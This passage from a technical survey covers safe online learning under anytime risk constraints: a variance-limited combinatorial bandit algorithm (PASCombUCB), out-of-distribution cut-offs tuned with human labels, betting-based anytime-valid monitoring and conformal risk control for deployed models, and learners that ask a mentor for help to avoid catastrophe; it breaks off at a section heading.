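A weaker requirement would be that each round's set is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Hou and colleagues reject this because it would allow about δT violations in T rounds, or about 250,000 in 5 million rounds when δ = 5%. The expected number of violations is the sum of the violation probabilities at each round, whether or not the rounds are independent.

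A learner can commit these violations deliberately. Suppose it already knows that a certain set is above the threshold and earns more than any set below it. It could pick that set with 5% probability in each round and satisfy the 5% requirement in every round, however long the run continues. The same strategy fails the whole-run constraint almost immediately, because the chance of completing 90 rounds without a violation is about 1%.

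### Ten items and a threshold of 0.4

In their main test, Hou and colleagues let the learner pick up to three of ten items. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Item | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.30 each | 0.01 each |

Items 1, 2 and 3 have the highest average rewards, with a total of 1.35. Their variances add up to 0.52, which exceeds the threshold of 0.4, so the set is unsafe. The best safe set is items 1, 3 and 4, with a total average reward of 1.25 and a total variance of 0.29. Of the 175 possible sets, only the nine that contain both item 1 and item 2 exceed the threshold.

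A variance of 0.24 is close to the maximum for a reward between 0 and 1, so items 1 and 2 each earn almost nothing about half the time and almost 1 otherwise. In the unsafe set, both earn almost nothing in about 27% of rounds, which leaves the advertiser with about 0.4 from item 3. The best safe set includes only one of these two items, item 1, and when it earns almost nothing, items 3 and 4 still bring in about 0.75.

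The learner is not given any of these figures, but it can use the fact that a reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. At the start, only single items are certain to be within the threshold of 0.4, because two items could have a total variance of up to 0.5. These single items replace the known safe action in earlier sections.

### Playing a promising set in parts

The algorithm of Hou and colleagues, PASCombUCB, first plays sets so small that they can't be unsafe, until it has some data on every item. It then repeats three steps:

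1. It calculates confidence bounds on the average reward and the variance of each item, and adds them up to get bounds for sets. A set is certified safe if the upper bound on its variance is within the threshold, and possibly safe if the lower bound is.

2. Among the possibly safe sets, it picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound on reward.

3. If that set is certified safe, the learner plays it. Otherwise it splits the set into parts that are each certified safe and plays them one after another, in separate rounds.

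A set can always be split into safe subsets because each item is safe on its own. Splitting loses no information, since the learner still observes each item in the set once, but it takes more rounds.

Because variances are never negative, adding an item can't make a set less risky. Smaller sets therefore serve the same purpose as blending in a safe action did in the linear problem. An item's variance is also the same in every set, so, unlike with the two finished campaigns, what the learner finds out about it in a small set applies to larger ones.

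As data accumulate, the learner can play a set in fewer parts. Suppose its estimates match the true variances and each has the same margin of error. The set of items 1, 3 and 4 then goes through these stages:

| Margin on each variance | How the learner plays the set | Rounds needed | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.175 | Three single items | 3 | 0.42 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.175 | A pair and a single item | 2 | 0.63 |
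| 0.05 or less | The whole set | 1 | 1.25 |

The last stage begins when each margin falls to 0.05. Item 1's variance can't exceed 0.25, which leaves 0.15 for items 3 and 4. Their true variances add up to 0.05, so their two margins can total at most 0.10. A margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it from 0.175 to 0.05 takes about 12 times as many observations.

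The learner also has to rule out the unsafe set of items 1, 2 and 3. In the early rounds it often picks this set, because it has the highest average reward and the data don't yet show that it is unsafe. But the learner always plays the set in parts, for example items 1 and 3 in one round and item 2 in the next, and these rounds eventually provide evidence that the set is unsafe. When the margins for items 1 and 2 have shrunk to 0.04, the lower bounds on their variances are 0.20 each. Any further data push their sum above 0.4, and the learner removes all nine unsafe sets from the list at once.

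With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never plays an unsafe set, because the bounds on the variances hold at every sample size at once. They are therefore anytime-valid, and the learner doesn't have to divide δ among the rounds as the union bound would require. For n observations, the margin is proportional to

√(ln(ln(n)/ω) / n)

apart from small constants, where ω sets the confidence level. The double logarithm makes continuous checking cheap, as ln(ln(n)) rises only from 1.9 at a thousand observations to 2.6 at a million.

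### What finding and checking the best set costs

Each pass through the three steps can lose reward in two ways. The learner may pick a set that earns less than the best safe one, and it may have to split its chosen set over several rounds. If it picks the best safe set, items 1, 3 and 4, but plays them one at a time, it earns 1.25 over three rounds. Playing the whole set in each round would have earned 3.75, so the learner loses 2.5.

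The regret bound keeps the two kinds of loss apart. Whatever the items' average rewards, the regret is at most a constant times

√(K·L·T·ln(T)) + L·K²·ln(1/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the smallest distance between any set's variance and the threshold. The first part is the cost of finding the best set. It has the same form as the bound for CUCB, a standard method without a safety constraint, as given in *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025). The second part is the cost of checking safety. For a fixed δ it does not grow with the length of the run, so a long enough run makes it negligible by comparison.

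The number of samples needed for checking depends far more on Δ, the distance to the threshold, than on δ. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies the number of samples by 4.6. Halving Δ multiplies it by 4, and dividing Δ by 10 multiplies it by 100.

Hou and colleagues also derive a bound for a particular collection of items, which shows that the learner must confirm that the best safe set is safe. The part of the bound that comes from this check is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between that set's variance and the threshold. In the test, the threshold is 0.40 and the distance is 0.11. If the threshold were 0.30, the best safe set would be the same, but the distance would be 0.01 and this part of the bound would be 121 times as large.

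The learner must also rule out unsafe sets that would earn more than the best safe one, such as items 1, 2 and 3. Reward data can't eliminate these sets, so the learner has to show that their variance is too high. It can rule out an unsafe set with a lower reward by showing either that its variance is too high or that its reward is too low, whichever it establishes first. Once it knows that a set earns too little, it no longer needs to know whether the set is safe. For example, it never has to certify items 8, 9 and 10 as a set. This saves a lot of work compared with checking the safety of every set before looking for the best one.

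Much of this cost is unavoidable. If K³ is at most L², so that sets are small relative to the catalogue, there are problems in which every algorithm that satisfies the constraint has a regret of at least a constant times

√(K·L·T) + min(L·ln(1/δ) / Δ², T)

The first part is smaller than in the upper bound by a factor of √ln(T), which is about 4 for 5 million rounds. The second part is smaller by a factor of K², which is 9 for sets of three. Hou and colleagues attribute the K² to the design of PASCombUCB and consider it acceptable because advertisers usually show only a few adverts at a time.

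The T inside the minimum covers cases where Δ is so small that checking would take longer than the run. If sets can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks over time. The linear problem had the same difficulty when the known safe action was too close to the threshold.

### Demanding too much certainty

A designer might want δ to fall as runs get longer. If δ shrinks like 1/T, ln(1/δ) grows only logarithmically with T. For 5 million rounds, δ would be one in 5 million and ln(1/δ) would be about 15, compared with 3 for δ = 5%.

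Hou and colleagues prove that if δ shrinks exponentially, the regret of any algorithm grows in proportion to T, so the learner never gets close to the performance of the best safe set. Their result holds for every collection of items.

An advert that has earned exactly 0.5 in each of n rounds may have a variance of zero. But an advert that earns 0.5 half of the time, and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability, has a variance of 0.125 and would produce the same record with probability 1/2ⁿ. If a certain set stays within the threshold only when the advert's variance is zero, the learner needs enough rounds to make 1/2ⁿ no larger than δ. Five rounds are enough for δ = 5%, and 20 for one in a million. If δ is 1/2ᵀ, the learner needs all T rounds of the run. Until it has enough rounds, it has to play smaller sets and loses reward in every round.

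The theorem also covers rates in between. If ln(1/δ) grows like the square root of T, so does the minimum regret, which is no worse than the regret the learner may have anyway from looking for the best set. Safety becomes the main source of regret in the worst case only if δ shrinks faster than this. An advertiser can therefore use a very small δ, and a set whose variance is just below the threshold is much more likely to cause problems than an extreme δ.

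### Three simulated experiments

Hou and colleagues compared PASCombUCB with CombUCB1, which ignores risk. CombUCB1, as described in *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2014), calculates an upper confidence bound on each item's average reward, plays the set whose bounds have the highest total, and updates its estimates from the rewards of the items it played. PASCombUCB used δ = 5% throughout.

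The first experiment measured how much regret the safety constraint adds when every set is already safe. With a risk threshold of 0.6, all 175 sets are safe, but the algorithm isn't given this information and can start only with single items and pairs. Its regret rose quickly at first and levelled off after about 400,000 of the million rounds. From then on it did about as well as CombUCB1. With a threshold of 0.751, it had nothing to check, because the risk of three items is at most 0.75, and its regret was similar to that of CombUCB1 from the start.

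In the second experiment, the threshold was 0.4 and the run lasted 5 million rounds. CombUCB1 settled on items 1, 2 and 3. At the ten recorded points, it had exceeded the threshold in 99.90% to 99.99% of rounds, compared with 0.00% for PASCombUCB. PASCombUCB's reward grew slowly for about 1.5 million rounds, then faster once it had established that the best safe set was safe.

The cautious phase was longer than in the first experiment, probably in part because the learner needed more precise estimates. With a threshold of 0.6, it can certify items 1, 2 and 3 as a set once the margin on item 3's variance is down to 0.06. With a threshold of 0.4, it needs margins below 0.04 on items 1 and 2 to rule that set out, which takes more than twice as many observations.

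Even after the cautious phase, PASCombUCB earns about 0.1 less per round than CombUCB1, because the best safe set earns 1.25 and the unsafe one 1.35. This 7% loss comes from the risk limit itself and doesn't count as regret.

The violation rates clearly separate the two methods, but the constraint doesn't limit the share of rounds with violations. A single violation makes a run fail, and with rounding, 0.00% of 5 million rounds could include up to 250. The share of runs with any violation, which Fiedler and colleagues reported for SafeOpt, would test the guarantee more directly. For PASCombUCB, the proof supports the whole-run guarantee more strongly than this experiment does.

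The third experiment tested how the additional regret from checking safety depends on the distance between a set's variance and the threshold. All ten items had a variance of 0.01, so every set of three had a variance of 0.03. The researchers fixed the run at 2 million rounds, raised the threshold from 0.14 to 0.72 in ten steps, and measured how much more regret PASCombUCB had than CombUCB1. This additional regret was almost exactly proportional to one over the squared distance, as the theory predicts, and a linear fit explained 99.6% of the variation. The predicted additional regret is about 40 times as large at the lowest threshold as at the highest.

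The four lowest thresholds in this experiment are below 0.25. At these thresholds, the general limit on the variance of a reward no longer guarantees that even a single item is safe, so the learner again needs to know a safe action from another source.

A cautious phase of 1.5 million rounds may be tolerable for a large website that chooses adverts millions of times a day, but it rules the method out for a clinical trial with 30 patients or a drone that can make only a few dozen test flights. SafeOpt needed so few tests partly because it assumed that similar settings have similar effects, whereas PASCombUCB learns about each item separately. PASCombUCB might need fewer rounds if it used features of the adverts to predict their variance, just as the linear methods use features to predict cost.

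### What a limit on variance leaves out

Unusually good results raise variance just as unusually bad ones do. Suppose one advert earns 0.6 in nine rounds out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while another earns 0.4 in nine and 1 in the tenth. Both have a variance of 0.032, although only the first ever earns less than its usual amount. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013), an early study of risk in bandit problems, lists this symmetry among the criticisms of variance, since investors, for example, mind only losses. A learner with a limit on variance may therefore reject a set because it sometimes does unusually well.

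A low variance doesn't guarantee a good result either. An advert that never earns anything has a variance of zero, so it is as safe as an item can be under this definition. The maximisation of reward steers the learner away from such items, but the constraint does not. Even a set within the threshold can fall well short of its average. By a standard inequality, the chance that a set's reward is at least a below its average is at most

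variance / (variance + a²)

For a variance of 0.4 and a shortfall of 1, this is 29%. An advertiser who needs a minimum income in every round would have to limit the probability of earning less.

Conditional value-at-risk, one of the alternatives covered by *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, is the average result in a chosen worst share of rounds, such as the worst quarter. In that quarter, items 1, 2 and 3 would earn roughly 0.4 on average, and items 1, 3 and 4 roughly 0.6, so this measure also favours the safer set. The algorithms in *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2021) look for the set with the best conditional value-at-risk, but they don't keep this measure within a fixed threshold in every round, so they don't provide an anytime safety constraint.

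The sum of the variances is also the wrong measure of a set's risk if the items' rewards move together. If three adverts each have a variance of 0.1, the sum is 0.3, which is within the threshold of 0.4. But if all three are for beach holidays and their revenue rises and falls in step with the weather, the variance of their total revenue is 0.9. To detect this, the learner would have to estimate how the adverts' rewards vary together, which it could do only for adverts it had shown in the same round.

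The method also assumes that the items' averages and variances stay the same throughout the run, which is doubtful for adverts that people get tired of. The learner must also know the length of the run, T, in advance, because it uses T to set some of its confidence levels. It makes them strict enough that the chance of a bad estimate, multiplied by the number of rounds it could spoil, stays small. An advertiser with no end date would have to plan in stages, and would have to divide δ among them to get a guarantee that covers all the stages together.

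Picking the most promising set can itself be hard when the catalogue is large. A computer can check all 175 sets of up to three items from a catalogue of ten, but a catalogue of 1,000 has more than 166 million such sets. The learner has to find the set with the highest total reward among those whose lower bounds on variance stay within the threshold. This is a knapsack problem with variance in place of weight, similar to the one McMahan and Zhu used to show that anytime budgets are hard to optimise.

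### Later work on the same problems

Two later papers address separate parts of this problem. *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* introduces CMOSS, an algorithm that aims to efficiently remove a logarithmic factor from the regret (the reward lost while learning which set is best). CUCB and similar methods have this factor, and earlier alternatives avoid it but need much more computation. CMOSS has no safety constraint, so it doesn't reduce the safety checking that made the cautious phases in the experiments so long.

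Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the realised cost of a dose, which is closer to what an advertiser or a patient cares about. But their learner must be given an upper bound on the size of the noise, while PASCombUCB learns the variances from data. Their δ also covers only a single round, so it allows the roughly δT violations that Hou and colleagues wanted to exclude. Dividing δ among the rounds makes the permitted dose shrink as the planned run gets longer. PASCombUCB avoids this because a set's variance is fixed, so the learner has to establish it only once, whereas each new realised cost is another chance to exceed the limit.

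## Warning thresholds for deployed models: error rates that hold at all times

PASCombUCB can check its data after every round because its confidence bounds hold simultaneously at every sample size. Engineers who monitor a deployed model need the same property because they keep looking at new data and acting on it. One of their tasks is to decide when a perception system's output can be trusted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for the European market that meets a Chinese traffic sign. A classifier trained only on European signs may confidently label it as one of those, so the car needs a separate detector that warns of unfamiliar inputs.

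### Unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar

The detector gives an input a higher score the more it resembles the training data. The model handles inputs that score above a cut-off, and the detector flags the rest for a person to handle. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) defines the false positive rate as the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar. "Positive" means familiar here, so a false positive is a missing warning, not a false alarm. This rate is the risk, and the threshold is 5%.

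Before deployment, developers have plenty of familiar data but rarely know which unfamiliar inputs the model will encounter. They therefore usually choose a cut-off at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This cut-off does not control the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite false positive rates of 60% to 96% on OpenOOD, a benchmark for such detectors.

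### Lowering the cut-off as people label inputs

Their remedy is to learn the cut-off during deployment. At first it is so high that the system flags everything. This is the known safe action, because no unfamiliar input can slip through while a person looks at every one. As inputs arrive, the system repeats three steps:

1. It asks a person to label the input as familiar or unfamiliar. It does this for every flagged input and for a random 20% of those it accepts.

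2. For each possible cut-off, it estimates the false positive rate from the unfamiliar inputs found so far. An unfamiliar input that turns up in the random checks counts five times, because on average four others like it went unchecked.

3. It adds a confidence margin to each estimate and moves to the lowest cut-off for which the sum is at most 5%.

Suppose people have found 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and the margin is 3 percentage points, roughly as in the experiments. If 15 of them would pass a certain cut-off, the upper bound is 4.5%, so the system can use that cut-off. If 25 would pass, the upper bound is 5.5%, so the system can't use it.

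Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cut-off the system uses has a false positive rate of at most 5%, as long as the mix of unfamiliar inputs stays the same. This is an anytime safety constraint on the choice of cut-off. The margin in the proof is

√((3c/n) · (2·ln(ln(3cn/2)) + ln(2L/δ)))

where n is the number of unfamiliar inputs found and L the number of possible cut-offs. The factor c is 1 while people label everything, and it rises with the share of unfamiliar inputs that come from the random checks. As in PASCombUCB, the double logarithm keeps the price of continuous checking low.

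### How much people have to label

The system can't use any cut-off until the margin falls below 5%, so people label every input before then. In simulations, Vishwakarma and colleagues measured how long this takes and how long the system then takes to get close to the best cut-off, whose false positive rate is exactly 5%. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Inputs before the first usable cut-off | Inputs until the rate is within 2.5 points of 5% | Inputs until it is within 1 point |
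|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 | 93,011 |

In every row, the first wait lasts for about 354 unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs carry no information about the false positive rate, so people have to label everything for longer when unfamiliar inputs are rarer.

In the simulated data, familiar inputs have an average score of 5.5 and unfamiliar ones an average of −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. The best cut-off accepts 89% of familiar inputs. If a fifth of inputs are unfamiliar, the detector flags about 277 out of every 1,000 and the random checks add about 145, so people still label 42% of the stream. Dropping the random checks would reduce this to 28%, but would leave no way to find what the detector misses.

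In these simulations and on image benchmarks with six scoring methods, a fixed cut-off produced error rates above the 5% threshold throughout. Using the estimate without a margin also led to error rates above the threshold, while adding a margin kept them below it.

However, Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a less cautious system than the one in the theorem, with smaller constants in the margin and δ set to 20%. With the proven constants and 1,000 possible cut-offs, the first wait would be about 17,000 unfamiliar inputs instead of 354. They chose the smaller constants by simulating coin tosses and counting how often the bound was wrong at each toss, not how often it was ever wrong during a run. In the experiments, a textbook bound that is valid only at a single sample size also stayed below 5%, so the results don't show that the stronger bound was necessary. Even ten runs without a failure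 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### When the unfamiliar inputs change

The theorem doesn't cover changes in the unfamiliar inputs, which are likely in a system that runs for years. In further experiments, such a change came after 50,000 inputs. In the simulated version, the average score of unfamiliar inputs rose from −6 to −5, which raised the false positive rate at the old best cut-off from 5% to about 8%.

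A system that uses all its data reacts slowly to change because the old labels outnumber the new ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use only the most recent unfamiliar inputs. A smaller window detects a change sooner, but its margin can never become very small. With a window of 5,000 inputs, the margin stays at about 1.5 points, so the system has to aim for an estimated rate of 3.5% and flags more familiar inputs than necessary.

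If the lower confidence bound is above 5%, the system treats the inputs as having changed. It can then discard its data, flag every input and start again. This immediately reduces the false positive rate to zero, but people must go back to labelling every input. Until the change is detected, the system exceeds the 5% limit, and the theorem does not bound how long this lasts. In the tests, a window of 10,000 gave the best compromise.

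A change in the familiar inputs doesn't affect the false positive rate. It can only make more work for people, if those inputs start to look stranger.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the scoring method on the new labels, so that the detector better distinguishes the two kinds of input. Labels used to train a scoring method can't also give a fair estimate of its errors, so the proof covers a version that tests each new scoring method only on inputs that arrive later. This proof too assumes that the inputs don't change, and the paper reports temporary violations when they do.

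### Why repeated checks break an ordinary bound

An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of failing at a sample size fixed in advance. If engineers calculate a new bound from fresh, independent data every day, the chance of at least one failure in 100 days is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Checks on a single growing dataset share data, so the chance of at least one failure rises more slowly, but with normally distributed data it still exceeds one third after 100 evenly spaced checks and approaches 100% as the checks continue.

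Monitoring of a deployed model has no set end. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample size will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless stream, even if the model never gets worse. The detector risks the opposite error. It always looks for the lowest cut-off that the data seem to allow, so one lucky stretch is enough to make it accept too much.

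One way to deal with this is to divide δ among the checks, giving each later check a smaller share, as in the car example. Much of the recent work on monitoring instead uses an argument based on betting. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies this argument to models that predict loan defaults, and reports that researchers have already used such methods to monitor predictive risk, calibration, fairness and forecasts.

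### Betting against an error rate

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a system's error rate is at least 5%. Each correct output increases the gambler's money by 5%, and each error reduces it by 95%. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the money changes on average by a factor of

0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1

so the game is fair. If the error rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Statisticians call the gambler's money in such a fair game a test martingale, provided it starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the game may also be unfavourable, they call it a test supermartingale.

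Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. If the claim is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 5%, this means the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final amount is at most $1. If more than 5% of games reached $20, the average would exceed $1.

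A gambler reaching $20 is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that the error rate is below 5%, no matter when it happens or how often anyone looked. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses this argument to monitor control systems while they run. It contrasts the argument with Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for one moment only.

With no errors, the gambler reaches $20 after 62 outputs. An ordinary test needs 59 correct outputs in a row for the same confidence, so being able to check at any time requires three more. One error raises the total number of correct outputs needed to 123. With half the stake, the gambler needs 122 correct outputs if there are no errors and 148 if there is one. The gambler may change the stake as results come in, but has to fix it before seeing the next output.

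All this depends on the bets being fair, which requires that the order of the errors carries no information. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a betting monitor on five real data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor watched a system that corrected forecasts as it ran, and bet that the system's errors would start to look different from recent ones. At a 5% level, no more than about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial scores that were independent, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 run in 60.

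Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct, since weather and traffic do change. But Han and Qu also ran the complete system on simulated data that contained no change, and all 60 runs raised alarms, so something in the correcting system made the bets unfair. Each alarm also made the system adjust its forecasts more aggressively, which increased one forecasting model's error about twelvefold during one disturbance in the weather data.

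### Prediction sets that stay within the threshold

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses such bets to control the risk of models that return several possible answers. For example, an image classifier can list the most likely labels until their probabilities add up to a level β. At β = 1 it lists every label, which is safe but uninformative. The risk is the probability, averaged over images, that the list misses the true label, and the threshold in the experiments is 10%.

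Each level β has its own gambler, who bets against the claim that the level's risk is at least 10%. The system lowers β only past levels whose gamblers have reached $20. With probability at least 95%, every level it ever uses has a risk of at most 10%. Xu and colleagues don't have to divide δ among the gamblers, because the system can choose an unsafe level only by passing the level where the risk is exactly 10%, and that happens only if that level's gambler reaches $20 by luck. Vishwakarma and colleagues' margin, in contrast, grows with the number of cut-offs.

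Labels from experts are expensive, so the system may also choose which images to have labelled, within a budget of 30% in the experiments. The best policy requests labels most often for images where the model's errors are hardest to predict. The system weights each labelled error by the inverse of the probability that it would request that image's label. Poor guesses about where errors occur slow the search for a safe threshold but don't invalidate the guarantee on the error rate.

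In simulations and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, fewer than 5% of runs had any violation. This directly tests the whole-run guarantee. For the same number of labels, the selective policies also reached a lower β than labelling at random or labelling everything.

### What a calibration set guarantees

Conformal prediction, the standard method for building such sets, uses a calibration set of labelled examples instead of bets. Developers choose the size of the answer sets so that they miss the true answer for about 10% of these examples. The method guarantees that the answer set for the next input has at most a 10% chance of missing the true answer. But this probability is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, and they have only one. With 500 examples, there is a 48% chance that the miss rate in use is above 10%, according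 to *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026).

Other methods guarantee, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that the calibration set at hand gives a miss rate within the threshold. They do so for one size of calibration set, whereas developers often keep adding examples and recalculating. Hultberg and colleagues extend the guarantee to all sizes at once:

P(miss rate ≤ 10% at every size n of the calibration set) ≥ 1 − δ

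All three methods choose the smallest answer sets whose miss rate on the calibration examples is at most 10% minus a margin, and they differ in the size of that margin. For δ = 10%, where it applies, the formulas give these margins in percentage points:

| What the guarantee covers | Margin with 500 examples | Margin with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all calibration sets | 0.2 | 0.01 |
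| One calibration set of a fixed size | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| A growing calibration set, at every size | 4.6 | 1.2 |

Most of the extra caution comes from no longer averaging over calibration sets. Covering all sizes instead of one adds 1 point with 500 examples and half a point with 10,000.

The margin that holds for all sizes shrinks in proportion to √(ln(ln n)/n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that this rate is optimal. If developers fix in advance margins that shrink any faster, the probability that the miss rate stays within the threshold at every size is zero. The margin for a fixed size shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√n, so a system that keeps recalculating with it is certain to exceed the threshold eventually.

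At the start, with fewer than 53 examples, the margin is larger than the threshold, so the system has to return every possible answer. For a threshold of 5%, this phase lasts about twice as long. The method also works when the inputs in use differ from the calibration data, but only if the developers know how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

### A running error rate for released answers

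*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses betting to decide which of a language model's answers to release. It filters the answers without changing the model, unlike RePO, which trains the model to make each response safe. In their motivating example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers its assistant releases to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The hospital can't average its results with those of other hospitals or wait for a quarterly figure, and it retrains the model every week.

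The model answers each question five times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The system considers 15 confidence cut-offs, each with a gambler who bets only on the answers that cut-off would release. The system uses the most permissive cut-off whose gambler has reached the target, and releases nothing if no gambler has reached it.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the following holds after every question:

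failed answers released so far / all answers released so far ≤ 5% + slack

If the reliability of the cut-offs doesn't drift, the slack shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers. No system that sometimes errs could give such a guarantee without slack, because if the first released answer fails, the error rate at that moment is 100%.

They tested the method on recorded answers from eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions. In 480 runs, the error rate never exceeded the threshold, even without the slack. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model got 31.5% wrong. With a threshold of 20%, the system released 39% of its answers, and 11% of those were wrong. The main comparison uses this threshold for the medical questions, four times what the hospital's contract allows. It uses 5% only for school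 mathematics, where the model's error rate was already 5%. When the researchers put the questions in adversarial orders, the error rate again stayed within the threshold in all 160 runs, but in 9 of the 16 set-ups the system released no answers.

The betting method uses the result of the automatic check only to adjust later cut-offs. If a hospital can run the check before releasing an answer, it could withhold every answer that fails, and the error rate in the contract would be zero. The method is useful when the result comes too late for that. In either case, the guarantee covers only errors the check can detect.

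### Room for one very risky answer

The error rate in this guarantee is a running average, so good answers offset bad ones. If the first 1,000 released answers all pass, the next 52 can all fail without pushing the rate above 5%. The system would tighten its cut-off as failures came in, but only after releasing the failed answers. After those 1,000 passes, even an answer that is certain to be wrong would raise the rate only from 0% to 0.1%. The check also weights all failures equally, so an answer that recommends a fatal dose counts the same as one with a missing citation.

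If ρ_t is the risk of the answer at step t and τ the threshold, a limit on the running average requires

P((ρ_1 + … + ρ_T)/T ≤ τ for every T) ≥ 1 − δ

An anytime safety constraint is stricter than a limit on the running average because it limits each ρ_t separately. Like the reserve of a conservative bandit, a running average allows a single risk of any size after enough safe steps. "Anytime-valid" means that people may check the average as often as they like, not that the individual risks in it are limited.

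A running average can also delay an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a model's average error since deployment with its original error, and raises an alarm if the increase is clearly larger than a set tolerance. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 15%, and the tolerance is 1 point. Even with both rates known exactly, the average wouldn't pass 6% for about another 1,100 inputs, about 170 of them errors. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) limits the expected number of updates that make a deployed model worse. This expected number is an average over possible deployments, so a limit of 0.5 allows one harmful update in half of them.

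The prediction sets and the detector of Vishwakarma and colleagues don't average errors over time. Each cut-off has to keep the error rate within the threshold on its own, however cautious the earlier ones were. But both methods still average over inputs. In one of Vishwakarma and colleagues' examples, a model classifies brain scans as healthy or Alzheimer's disease, so a scan of any other disease is unfamiliar. Suppose 96% of the unfamiliar scans show a disease that the detector always flags, and 4% show one that it always accepts. The false positive rate is 4%, within the threshold at every moment, yet every patient with the rarer disease gets a wrong diagnosis unless their scan is picked for a random check.

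Someone could detect this from labels only by sorting the errors by disease and calculating a separate bound for each. A rare disease would then take far longer to reach the roughly 354 examples the detector needed before it could accept anything, and a previously unseen disease would have no examples.

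## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

The detector in the previous section makes some errors while it learns the right cut-off from people's labels, but a surgical robot that cuts an artery gets no second attempt on the same patient. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learners that can ask a mentor, such as a supervising surgeon, before they act. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. Another approach is to calculate the risk of each action and block any action whose risk might be too high.

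### Why learning theory permits catastrophe

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose a learner makes √T mistakes in T rounds, which is 1,000 in a million rounds and 10,000 in 100 million. The learner succeeds by the usual standard because the share of rounds with a mistake falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the number of mistakes keeps rising. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first 1,000 will almost certainly cause at least one.

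The usual standard makes sense only if good rounds later can make up for any mistake. Some models ensure this by resetting the environment after each episode, others by assuming that actions don't affect later inputs. Plaut and colleagues object that the resulting algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot. Training in a laboratory where every error is recoverable doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that the laboratory didn't include.

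### A product instead of a sum

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the entire run is therefore

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

and the learner tries to make this product as large as possible. The rounds don't have to be independent, because each payoff already takes the earlier rounds into account.

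| Payoffs in 100 rounds | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 99 rounds at 1, one at 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 100 rounds at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 99 rounds at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 100 rounds at 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The first two runs have the same average, but the first is certain to end in catastrophe. The 99 perfect rounds make up for the bad one when the rounds are added, but when they are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole product zero.

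If the product is at least 0.95, no step can have a risk above 5%. Bounding the product also limits how much small risks can add up over the run, which a per-step threshold does not do.

Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the actions the mentor recommends.

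### Why asking too rarely leads to catastrophe

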